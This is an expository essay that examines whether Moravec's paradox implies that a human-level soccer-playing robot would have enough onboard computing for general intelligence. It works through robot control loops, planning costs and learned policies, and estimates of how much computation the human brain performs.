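# Moravec's paradox and the computing power of soccer-playing humanoid robots

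## The paradox and the argument about soccer robots

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, were easy to give to machines, while seeing and moving were hard. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

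The remark followed two decades of disappointing results in robotics. Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs on such computers could already solve reasoning problems about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. The gap remained in 1991, when Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable.

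Marvin Minsky of MIT had worked on one of the block-stacking robots with Seymour Papert in the late 1960s. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) recalls that the robot needed hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of blocks in the camera image. Others recognised the robot's own hand, used touch to check what the camera had found, or confirmed after each step that the robot had done what was planned. Even keeping the robot from taking blocks out of the tower it was building turned out to be a research problem. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." People think seeing and grasping are easy because they are unaware of almost all the work involved.

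### Two claims under one name

Moravec's paradox can be read as two claims, which people conflate. The difficulty claim is that sensorimotor skills, which continuously turn sensing into movement (such as walking or kicking a moving ball), are harder for engineers to build than reasoning skills. The resource claim is that sensorimotor skills need more computation to run than reasoning skills.

The difficulty claim could be true of catching a ball while the resource claim is false. This would be the case if engineers spent twenty years working out how to make a robot catch, and the finished program was a short rule that the chip in a pocket calculator could run. The reverse would be true if any student could write the program in an afternoon, because it repeats one simple operation on every point of every camera image, but running it took a thousand times more arithmetic than playing chess.

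Most of the familiar evidence concerns how hard the tasks were to engineer. Minsky's hundreds of programs show how much code had to be written, but they are little evidence of how much arithmetic the robot did. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining each cat in a photograph only in the 2010s. Those dates show when engineers succeeded, but not whether the delay came from missing ideas or from slow computers.

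Moravec also argued, in 1991, that perception and movement need far more computing power than reasoning. By Moravec's estimate, an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times too weak at perception and movement. Mechanised reasoning was therefore "only about one millionth of the problem." The millionfold shortfall was an extrapolation about the brain, since no program yet perceived the world at human level and could be measured. Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles* gives a more direct reason why sensing needs so much computation. Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, and programs that extract meaning from that data weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses against small pieces of it. Some AI researchers believed that existing hardware was already sufficient and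 only programming ideas were missing, which Moravec found plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing."

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is a finding. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that a proper test would sample tasks of every kind and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for AI, and that nobody has done this. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both (judging how bright an image is) and tasks that are hard for both (predicting stock prices), so the remaining tasks are bound to suggest an inverse relation. Narayanan gives playing soccer as an example of a task that is interesting because it is easy for people and hard for AI. This criticism seems right about the difficulty claim as a general law. It weakens the resource claim much less, because the computing power a soccer program needs doesn't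 depend on why researchers chose soccer.

### Measuring computation

Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. Moravec (1998) wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that 1 MIPS is enough to follow a white line on a mottled background in live video. More recent work uses FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s, the number performed each second. The two units do not convert exactly. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg warned that MIPS figures depend heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec replied that the usual test suites agree to within a factor of two. Either unit will do for the soccer question, because the quantities there differ by factors of thousands.

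Running compute is the computation a system uses while it acts or answers, measured in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total computation used beforehand to learn a skill, measured in FLOP. By Erdil's figures, a human brain that does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, roughly thirty years, has used 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP on learning.

A person's brain both learns skills and carries them out, but a robot's training can happen on a separate computer, as Moravec foresaw in the 1998 paper. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than anything that fits in a robot, would do the training, and the manufacturer would copy the result into any number of robots with modest processors. The onboard computer, meaning the one inside the robot's body, then has to supply only the compute needed to run the trained program.

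It usually copies in a policy, a program that maps what the robot senses to what its joints do next. Nowadays this is most often a neural network. Engineers often produce policies by reinforcement learning, training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. The policy has to command every degree of freedom, or independent way the body can move. According to *The human in the loop* (Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2024), the humanoids in the RoboCup soccer competition have at least twenty: six in each leg, three in each arm and two in the neck.

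Memory, the amount of information a computer can hold, is a separate requirement from speed. It limits how large a program and how much knowledge the computer can use. Computers have tended to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated speed as the critical quantity and set memory aside. Moravec was less willing to do so, and said in the exchange with Hanson that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes.

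General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can. This standard applies to a whole system, hardware and software together.

### The soccer argument

If the resource claim is true, it seems to have a surprising consequence for humanoid robots:

1. Playing soccer at human level takes most of the computation that a human brain devotes to sensing and moving.
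2. Sensing and moving make up a large share of all the computation that the brain does.
3. Reasoning adds little on top.
4. So a robot that plays soccer at human level already carries a computer that would suffice for general intelligence.

This is an inference from Moravec's premises that Moravec did not draw in the 1991 or 1998 papers. It is also absent from the early writing on AI timelines where one might expect it. Bostrom's paper and the peer commentary both discuss when hardware will be good enough for human-level intelligence, but they compare computers with brains directly and do not use a robot's skill at a sport as the gauge. The closest idea is Moravec's forecast in *The Universal Robot* that robots would first acquire human perception and movement, along with an internal simulation of their surroundings. Engineers would then add a reasoning program, and the combination would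 have "most of the abilities of a human being."

The exact share in step 2 matters little. Suppose that soccer takes 70% of the brain's sensorimotor computation, and that sensorimotor computation is 70% of the brain's total. The robot's computer would then have about half the computing power of a brain. That factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in Bostrom's range for the whole brain, which spans a factor of a thousand, from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The argument therefore depends on steps 1 and 3.

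Step 1 infers what the task needs from what people use. A human player uses an entire visual and motor system because that is the equipment people have, but it doesn't follow that a robot needs as much computing power to play as well. Moravec forecast that the first generation of general-purpose robots, which would cross rough ground, climb stairs and handle most objects, would need a billion operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the 1991 figure for a whole brain. He compared such a machine to a reptile. Human-level soccer presumably needs more than that, but step 1 assumes the size of the difference without showing it. Rossi and colleagues report that RoboCup teams typically choose methods that need little computation, since their robots have to play without outside help. This is only weak evidence that soccer needs less computing power than people use, because those robots were nowhere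 near human level.

*Mind Children* supports step 3 by describing reasoning as "the thinnest veneer of human thought", a recent addition that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge lies beneath it. But the programs that made reasoning seem to need little computing power were narrow. Narayanan points out that the kind of symbolic reasoning Moravec had in mind works well only in closed domains with fixed rules, and fails where common sense is needed. Moravec's figures also changed. In 1991 he gave chess as an example of something an average computer did about as well as people. By 1998 his example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and he rated its special-purpose chips as equal to a general computer of 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of the same paper's estimate for the whole brain, which is far more than a millionth.

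Moravec took this as confirmation. On that reading, Kasparov's brain is so badly suited to chess that it applies only about a thirtieth of its power to the game. If so, reasoning adds little to the computing power a brain needs, because it makes inefficient use of machinery that evolved for other purposes. A robot could reuse its soccer computer for reasoning in the same way only if that computer is general-purpose. Moravec noted that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a single task, so an engineer with limited power available has a reason to build the specialised one. If the robot's chip could run only soccer, the argument would fail even if all the arithmetic were right. It might also fail if the robot had too little memory, since a soccer player does not need most of what a doctor or a lawyer has to know.

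Even if the argument is right, its conclusion is only about hardware, and it does not show that anyone has the software for general intelligence or knows how to write or train it. In the peer commentary, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen guessed that a few thousand dollars of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue without tying it to chess. If so, Clemmensen wrote in March 1998, the hardware for human-level AI was already available and the rest was "merely" (Clemmensen's quotation marks) a matter of programming. In the same exchange, Włodzisław Duch called speed "just one necessary condition" and the proper structure of the machine the other. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in a later comment on Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, also took Moravec to mean that enough computing power is a prerequisite, after which the research can really start,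 and said that Moravec never committed to how long that research would take.

### What counts as playing soccer

"Plays soccer" can mean at least three things: that a robot can find a ball and kick it without help, that it can play competitively against human amateurs in a match, or that it belongs to a team that can beat the winners of the World Cup. The BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?* reports that RoboCup has set the last of these as its goal for the middle of the century.

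Being able to find and kick a ball is not enough to support the soccer argument. A robot can do both on an empty pitch with a brightly coloured ball, and this clearly does not take most of a person's sensorimotor ability.

A match against the World Cup winners would also test things that have nothing to do with computing. A team may win because its robots have stronger motors, for example. Rossi and colleagues imagine a robot the size and shape of the goal, which would make an unbeatable goalkeeper, and a robot that loads the ball into a cannon. Either could help win the match without being an impressive achievement. Chess and Go did not have this problem because the machine only had to choose moves. Rossi and colleagues take up restrictions that Peter Stone, Michael Quinlan and Todd Hester proposed for this reason in a 2010 book chapter. No robot should be too fast, too strong or too precise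 to count as human-like, and teammates should communicate only through sounds that people can hear.

The amateur standard fits step 1 best. An ordinary adult who plays on Sundays is not exceptionally fast or strong, but has to run on uneven grass, keep track of the ball and twenty-one other players, take a knock without falling, and guess what an opponent will do next. A robot of similar speed and strength would have to rely on sensing and control to do the same.

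## What perception and movement require a robot to compute

Step 1 of the soccer argument assumes that a robot needs about as much computing to play soccer as a person uses. One way to check this is to list what a robot must compute to kick a ball and how much arithmetic each part takes. ARTEMIS, an adult-sized humanoid from UCLA, is a convenient example because *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole system that won the adult-size humanoid tournament at RoboCup 2024. The robot has twenty powered joints: five in each leg, four in each arm and two in the neck.

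### One kick through the control loop

To kick a ball, a robot repeats a cycle called a control loop many times a second. In each cycle, it takes an image, locates the ball and its own body, estimates where both will be by the time it can act, chooses a movement, sends commands to its joints, and measures the result.

The cameras produce far more data than any later step handles. Two colour cameras with 1280 by 720 pixels each, taking sixty images a second, deliver about 330 million numbers a second. Almost none of these numbers concern the ball, but the program can't determine in advance which ones to skip. ARTEMIS uses a neural network to reduce its images to a short list of objects, detecting balls, robots, goalposts and line crossings sixty times a second. To make the network faster, the team cut it to about 80% of its original size and ran it on a graphics processor. Simple rules then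 discard false detections by checking that a supposed ball has green turf around it, is the right size, and lies less than 30 cm above the ground.

The detector gives the ball's position relative to the camera, which sits on a turning head on a swaying body, so the program also needs the joint angles and the body's tilt. To aim at the goal, it needs the robot's position on the field too. ARTEMIS works this out from up to six landmarks. Matching any two of them to a map of the field gives a candidate position. Six landmarks make fifteen pairs, and a pair may fit several places because many corners look alike and the two halves of the field mirror each other. Correct candidates cluster together while wrong ones scatter, so the program averages a cluster near the robot's last known position. The calculations are ordinary trigonometry, although the method took ingenuity to design.

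By the time a robot acts on what it sees, the ball has moved. In *Predicting away Robot Control Latency*, Behnke, Egorova and colleagues (2004) measured this delay in their wheeled soccer robots by driving one back and forth and timing the gap between the command to reverse and the first sight of the robot reversing. Each stage of the control loop added a little delay, for a total of 100 to 150 milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

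If a ball rolls across the robot's path at 1 m/s and the delay is 100 milliseconds, the ball moves 10 cm during the delay, so a robot that kicks where it saw the ball is off by 10 cm. The Booster T1, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, kicks with the arch of its foot, which is 23 cm long (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*). A kick aimed with the middle of the arch has a margin of 11.5 cm on either side, only slightly more than the error. A smaller robot with a foot 10 cm long has a margin of only 5 cm, so it would miss or just graze the ball.

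The robot has to aim at where the ball will be, so it needs the ball's speed, which is hard to get from noisy images. If the position in each image is off by 2 cm, two images taken a sixtieth of a second apart can give a speed that is wrong by more than 2 m/s, twice the ball's actual speed. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, which combines many sightings. It moves the last estimate forward (new position = old position + speed × time), compares the result with the next sighting, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is small when the camera is unreliable. ARTEMIS's filter keeps six numbers for each object, three for position and three for velocity.

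A learned policy can estimate the ball's position without an explicit filter. Wang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, gave their policy the last second of observations and trained part of the network to reconstruct the ball's true position. In the second before a kick, the typical error was 19 cm, compared with 34 cm in the raw detections. They also switched off ball detection in simulation shortly before the kick. The robot still kicked the ball in more than 90% of trials when detection was off for 0.3 seconds or less, but it failed to kick in about 40% of trials with longer gaps.

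The robot must also predict its own movement, because the latest image doesn't yet show the effects of commands it is still carrying out. This delay was a serious problem for play, and Behnke and colleagues compensated for it with a neural network of 42 inputs, ten hidden units and four outputs. The network predicted where a robot would be four images later with an average error of 2.8 cm, compared with 5.0 cm for a linear predictor. Such a network has 460 connections, so running it thirty times a second requires almost no computing power, about 14,000 multiplications a second.

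Opponents are harder to predict, and Behnke and colleagues used simpler predictors for them because they did not know what commands the other team was sending. They thought anticipating opponents' actions would help, but considered learning during a game dangerous because collisions and broken-down robots would contaminate the data.

Next, the robot must choose a movement that brings its foot to the ball at the right moment and angle without tipping the body over. ARTEMIS splits this work among three programs. The first chooses whether to shoot or pass. The second plans a route as if the robot were an object sliding over the floor, with only two coordinates and a heading. The third controls the whole body a thousand times a second and fits the kick into the walking stride.

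The last program in the chain drives the motors. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) explains that in most learned systems, the policy sets a target position for each joint 5 to 50 times a second, and a simpler program turns the target into force, running up to 1,000 times a second. This program commonly calculates turning force as stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed. That takes a handful of operations per joint, or about 100,000 a second for twenty joints, so the only difficulty is finishing each calculation on time.

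The loop then has to correct for the foot striking the ball, the turf giving way a little, and perhaps another robot bumping into the kicker. *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the simplest model of a walking body, an upside-down pendulum whose weight stays at a fixed height h. Its sideways acceleration is (g/h) × (position of the weight − position of the support), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The further the body leans, the faster it falls. With the weight 0.8 metres up, a fall grows by about 40% every 100 milliseconds, so a correction that would have been enough at one moment may be too weak a tenth of a second later.

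### How the choices multiply

A robot cannot choose a movement by simulating every option and taking the best, because there are too many to test in time. If each of twenty joints can receive one of ten command levels, there are 10^20 possible combinations for a single step. A computer that tested a trillion combinations a second would need about three years to try them all, but the robot must decide in a fiftieth of a second. A kick requires a sequence of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows to 10^40 for two steps and 10^60 for three.

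A method called dynamic programming removes the explosion over time. It works backwards from the end of the movement and stores, for each state the robot could be in, the lowest cost of finishing from there. It never has to consider how the robot reached that state. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the work as proportional to

N × M^n × K^m

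where N is the number of time steps (the horizon), n the number of quantities that describe the robot's state, M the number of values the table holds for each, m the number of joints it commands, and K the number of command levels. Doubling the horizon now merely doubles the work. The trouble is n. Each joint has a position and a speed, so twenty joints need at least forty quantities, and with ten values for each the table has 10^40 entries. Lee calculates that six quantities with 101 values each already take more than 10^12 entries, or several terabytes.

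Contact with the ground also divides the planning problem into separate cases. A foot can push the body only while it touches the ground, and a gap of one millimetre is enough to prevent it. Most planning programs start with a movement and improve it by small changes. According to the survey, if a foot never touches the ground in that movement, small changes give no information about what touching would do. The program therefore has to choose the pattern of contacts separately and, in the worst case, try every possible sequence.

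A robot's two feet can each be on or off the ground, which gives four contact patterns. If a planner covers sixty time steps and can change the pattern at every step, there are 4^60 possible sequences, or about 10^36. If it must keep each pattern for ten steps, there are only 4^6 = 4,096. *Simultaneous Contact Sequence and Patch Planning for Dynamic Locomotion* (2025) uses this kind of minimum duration to reduce the search. Engineers can skip the search for ordinary walking on flat ground because the left and right feet alternate. Much of soccer involves this kind of walking, but a robot getting up after a fall or stumbling over another player doesn't follow such a simple sequence.

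Numbers such as 10^20 are not strong support for the resource claim, because they measure how much computation a bad method needs. Reasoning has the same problem, since a chess position offers about 35 legal moves and the possibilities multiply with every turn. Movement is easier than chess in one respect. A slightly stronger push from the ankle usually leads to a slightly different motion, so a program can improve a poor movement bit by bit, whereas a chess move can't be adjusted slightly.

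### Planning during play and learning beforehand

Model predictive control uses this smoothness while the robot is playing. The program starts with one guess at the commands for the next second or so of movement and simulates the result with a model of the robot's physics. It then calculates how to improve each command, repeats this a few times, and sends the first command to the joints. A moment later it starts again from new measurements.

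Lee shows that one forward simulation and one backward calculation are enough to find how every command affects the total cost. The computation grows in proportion to the horizon and, with the usual methods, roughly with the cube of the number of states and commands. A robot with twice as many joints therefore needs about eight times the computation, though a table would grow much faster.

A robot with twenty joints has 52 state quantities, including the position and orientation of its body, and 20 commands. The standard backward calculation takes roughly 600,000 operations for each step of the horizon, or about 35 million for sixty steps. Running five rounds of improvement fifty times a second therefore takes about 9 billion operations a second, not counting the physics simulation. That is about a ten-thousandth of 10^14 operations a second, the low end of Bostrom's range for the brain.

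Working systems are consistent with a figure of this order. *Real-time Whole-body Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) plans for nineteen actuators over sixty time steps of 0.02 seconds, using eight threads of a desktop processor. It leaves out the other upper-body joints because they affect the robot's motion too little to justify the extra complexity. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control* (2025) instead approximates the curved relations between force and motion with straight lines. That was enough for Nadia, a hydraulic humanoid, to walk while replanning its lower-body motion about 333 times a second, though it planned only 0.2 seconds ahead.

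A planner's method can affect its computing time more than how far ahead it looks. *Centroidal Trajectory Generation and Stabilization based on Preview Control* (2025) compares planners that track little more than the body's overall motion. One needed 20 milliseconds per update to look three seconds ahead, and another needed 1 millisecond to look half a second ahead. The paper's own method took at most 0.4 milliseconds to look two seconds ahead. In the simulations of *Right Model, Right Time* (2026), using a detailed model for the immediate future and a crude one for what comes later also reduced planning time. However, some combinations made the walking unstable, possibly because they also looked less far ahead.

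*Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) reports that earlier programs of this kind on humanoids were generally too slow to control a robot as it moved, and attributes the change to both faster computers and better software. So the resource claim was partly right for whole-body planning, because hardware was a bottleneck for a time, although the computing power needed was far below estimates for the brain's.

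The alternative is to learn a policy before the match. Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, did this for a Booster T1 with 23 joints. In simulation, they first trained a "teacher" policy, which was given the ball's exact position, to chase the ball and then to kick it towards the goal. Next they trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using the kind of information a real robot has: body measurements fifty times a second, but ball positions only about ten times a second, with added errors and gaps. The student chose its own actions, and in the situations that resulted, including those caused by its mistakes, it received the teacher's action as the correct answer. Finally, they trained the student further by reinforcement learning, with limits on jerky or unsafe movements. On the real robot, it succeeded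 in 66.7% of attempts, averaged over five arrangements of ball and goal.

During play the robot runs only the student, whose main layers have a few hundred units each. It doesn't search through command combinations, simulate the future or need a separate search over contacts. *NAS* (2024), a paper on planning footsteps, notes that learned policies have handled varied contacts without explicitly modelling which contacts to make. Instead, the training computer had to simulate a great many missed kicks and falls in advance.

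An engineer can give a planner a new goal by changing what it minimises, whereas a learned policy may need more training to do anything its training did not cover. Many systems combine the two, for example by using a learned network to supply the planner's first guess. A policy can need very little computing power to run even when its training took an enormous amount, so a robot's skill on the pitch is poor evidence of how powerful its onboard computer is.

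### Four meanings of "computationally expensive"

When people call movement computationally demanding, they may mean that it requires many operations per second, a fast response, a lot of memory, or a lot of training experience. The resource claim is only about operations per second.

A computer can perform many operations per second and still respond too late, although a faster chip often helps with both. Zhang and Deng report that the large models now used to control robot arms take 50 to 300 milliseconds for each answer. A data centre could run a thousand copies in parallel, and each answer would still take just as long. The nervous system deals with its own delays partly by keeping some paths short. When a load stretches a muscle, a reflex through the spinal cord begins to restore the limb's position within roughly 30 milliseconds, and a response through the cortex follows 20 to 30 milliseconds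 later. Soccer differs from chess much more clearly in its deadlines than in the amount of arithmetic it requires, since a chess player can think for several minutes but a soccer player who is falling over has far less time to react.

The amount of memory a robot needs depends on the method. Lee's table for six quantities would fill several terabytes. The student policy of Xu and colleagues uses a history of fifty observations of 84 numbers each, or 4,200 numbers in total. Neither figure is much help in estimating the memory that general intelligence needs.

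Training experience may be the most serious shortage of the four. With a simulator, engineers can use computation to generate experience, and this works well for kicking. The Tsinghua policy needed about 76 seconds of recorded human walking, 30 seconds of recorded kicks and an hour of data on the camera's errors, and the rest of its training took place in simulation. Where simulators are poor, the data must come from real robots. Zhang and Deng observe that policies trained on more than a million recorded robot movements still fail at everyday handling tasks that a seven-year-old manages. They attribute this to the design of the systems and not only to a shortage of data. Whether the cause is design or data, a faster onboard computer would not by itself enable robots to do these tasks.

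### Machines that move with little computation

In the late 1980s the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that walked down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and gravity replaces the energy lost when a foot lands. If the machine's shape and weight are right, a stride that is slightly too long leads to one closer to normal, so small disturbances die out over a few steps without a control program to correct them.

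Springs can also replace some computation. Zhang and Deng describe a robot wrist with elastic parts that helps fit a peg into a hole. When the peg touches the sloping rim, the contact force pushes it into line without sensing or computation. A springy leg likewise absorbs a bump before any measurement could reach a processor. But the designer fixes the stiffness once, and a soccer player needs a stiff leg for some movements and a loose one for others.

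Even if it is fair to say that such a body performs a computation of its own, this doesn't support the soccer argument, because a spring can't run a reasoning program.

Rodney Brooks of MIT argued against heavy computation in software. Robots of the 1970s and early 1980s typically built a detailed internal model of their surroundings and planned with it before moving. In 1986 Brooks proposed connecting sensing directly to action through layers of simple behaviours. A bottom layer might keep the robot from hitting things while the next made it wander, and higher layers could override lower ones. Each layer consisted of finite-state machines, devices that switch between a few fixed conditions according to simple rules. Genghis, a six-legged robot that Brooks's group built in the late 1980s, used twelve motors and 57 of these machines to walk over rough ground. In *Intelligence without Representation*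 (1991), Brooks argued that a robot has little need to store a description of the world when it can look at the world again. His approach later influenced many RoboCup teams.

In soccer, a robot can't rely only on its current view, because the delay makes even a new image out of date and an opponent can hide the ball. ARTEMIS therefore remembers where the ball was. It also works out which parts of the field other robots are hiding, so that it doesn't discard the memory merely because the ball is out of sight. This is a very small internal model. Brooks seems to have been right that a robot can do much without a detailed model, but wrong if he meant that it needs no model at all.

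These machines are counterexamples to the strongest form of the resource claim, that any competent movement takes a great deal of computing. They do not show how much human-level soccer takes, because McGeer's walkers could not stop, turn or kick, and Genghis moved like an insect. But they suggest that most of the computing is needed for something other than controlling the legs. A planner can control a whole body with roughly 10^10 operations a second, a learned policy can do it with far fewer, and McGeer's walkers needed no computing for one gait on one slope.

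Moravec's argument about the senses holds up better. A robot has to process its camera images however its body is designed, and a program that recognises objects performs many operations on each of those hundreds of millions of numbers. But the robot only has to find one ball and a few landmarks, which is much less than a person sees on a pitch.

The largest unknown is how much computing a robot needs to deal with other players. The Tsinghua policy receives only the positions of the ball and the goal, so it can't respond to opponents or work with teammates. Amateur play requires both, often with other players partly hidden from view, and this may take a great deal of computing. But guessing what other people intend is at least as much reasoning as perception, so a large requirement would only weakly support the idea that seeing and moving use most of the brain's computing power.

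## Estimates from nervous tissue

A whole-body planner that needs about 10^10 operations a second uses little computing power only in comparison with a brain, and nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs. The published figures are estimates, scaled up to the whole brain from a small piece of nervous tissue or from a count of the signals that neurons send. The soccer argument relies on such estimates both in its conclusion, which depends on some amount of computing power being enough for general intelligence, and in step 2, which depends on sensing and moving taking up a large part of that amount.

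### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes a sheet of about 100 million neurons whose output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of a million fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about one patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement there. The retina processes about ten images a second. Vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video, so doing the retina's work takes

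1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, ten times the figure he had used in 1991.

Only the first half of this calculation compares tissue with a program. The second half assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina.

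Moravec also estimated the brain's memory by assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. That makes 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes), or one megabyte for each MIPS, which is the usual ratio in computers. The match doesn't confirm either number, since Moravec attributes the ratio in computers to what customers choose to buy. Erdil also gets 100 terabytes, but he uses the same method, assigning one eight-bit number to each synapse.

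### Scaling by volume or by neurons

In the 1998 peer commentary, Sandberg objected that tissue varies too much for volumes to be comparable, and counted neurons instead. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might be ten to a hundred times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by this ratio gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, so by this measure Moravec's total is ten to a hundred times too large.

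The estimates differ because they assume different amounts of work per neuron. Dividing the retina's 1,000 MIPS among its neurons gives each one ten instructions per second. Moravec's total for the brain works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He therefore assumes that an average brain neuron does a hundred times as much work as an average retinal neuron, whereas scaling by neuron count treats the two as equal.

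Moravec defended comparing nervous tissue by volume instead of by number of neurons. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should favour whichever arrangement computes more in the same space. He suggested that a single neuron with ten thousand synapses might compute as much as fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. This is a sensible argument against counting neurons, but it is less convincing as evidence that all nervous tissue computes equally per unit of volume, because different parts of the brain do different jobs under different constraints.

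Sandberg pointed to one such constraint, that the retina has to be a thin sheet. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may fit much more computing into the same space. Moravec accepted that the retina was not typical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of one that could be convincingly compared with a program. He thought his total could be too high, because vision is so important and space in the eye so tight that evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely. It could also be too low, because other tissue doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have produced better designs there.

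A simpler problem is that Moravec underestimates the retina's size. He describes it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times as large. But an adult's retina covers roughly ten square centimetres. At the same thickness, the brain would be only about 3,000 times as large, and the total would fall to about 3 million MIPS, which is within the range that Sandberg's neuron counts imply.

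Comparing the brain with the retina by mass, energy use or synapses gives still other ratios. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed them in a 2020 investigation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found scaling factors from 1,000 to 1,000,000. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, applies these factors to Moravec's estimate for the retina and gets 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Moravec's estimate for the brain is near the top of this range.

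### What the retina does

Paul Hughes, another contributor to the peer commentary, thought Moravec had overlooked the complexity inside each neuron. Neurons contain microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Hughes argued that if these process information, the estimates of speed and memory must rise at least a hundredfold.

Moravec answered that his calculation did not depend on how neurons work. It compared the output of the whole retina with that of a program, so it already included anything that microtubules contribute there. Włodzisław Duch saw no evidence that they contribute at all. He noted that every cell with a nucleus has microtubules, so if they did the thinking, it would be hard to explain why minds depend so much on brains. He suggested that anyone who believed in microtubule computing should first use it to explain the behaviour of a paramecium,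 a single-celled organism.

Moravec's answer to Hughes is good if the retina only detects edges and motion, a condition he acknowledged himself: "Unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects." Carlsmith reports that the retina does much more. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and signal that something it predicted has failed to appear.

Researchers have since tried to capture this extra work by training neural networks to predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith estimates that a network of this kind covering the whole retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. That is at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina, and scaling it up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith puts little weight on these numbers, which depend heavily on image size and on how the models would grow to cover a million output cells. The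 networks may also do far more arithmetic than the task requires, since nobody designed them to be efficient.

### Counting signals

The alternative is to count the signals neurons send one another. Sandberg tried this for the cortex. He grouped its 30 billion neurons into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes (electrical pulses) per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's total.

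The result is sensitive to rounding. Thirty billion neurons in groups of 100 make 3 × 10^8 columns, and because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, using this figure instead of 10^8 would raise the estimate ninefold. Moravec made the more basic objection that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," and that how much useful computing a given number of switching events achieves depends on how the tissue is organised.

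*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) also relies mainly on counting signals. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, rather than the fewest that would work. In his analogy, someone who counts the bricks in an old bridge learns that this many are enough to cross the river, but not whether a better builder could use half as many.

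For signals passing between neurons, his calculation is

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP per spike is enough for a simple model in which each arriving spike adds a weighted amount to the receiving neuron. The upper value of 100 allows for complications. The assumed firing rate is at least a hundred times lower than Sandberg's. Erdil assumes 100 trillion synapses, 1 to 100 firings per second and one multiply-and-add step per firing, which gives a range of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. In December 2024, he still referred readers to Carlsmith for more detailed estimates.

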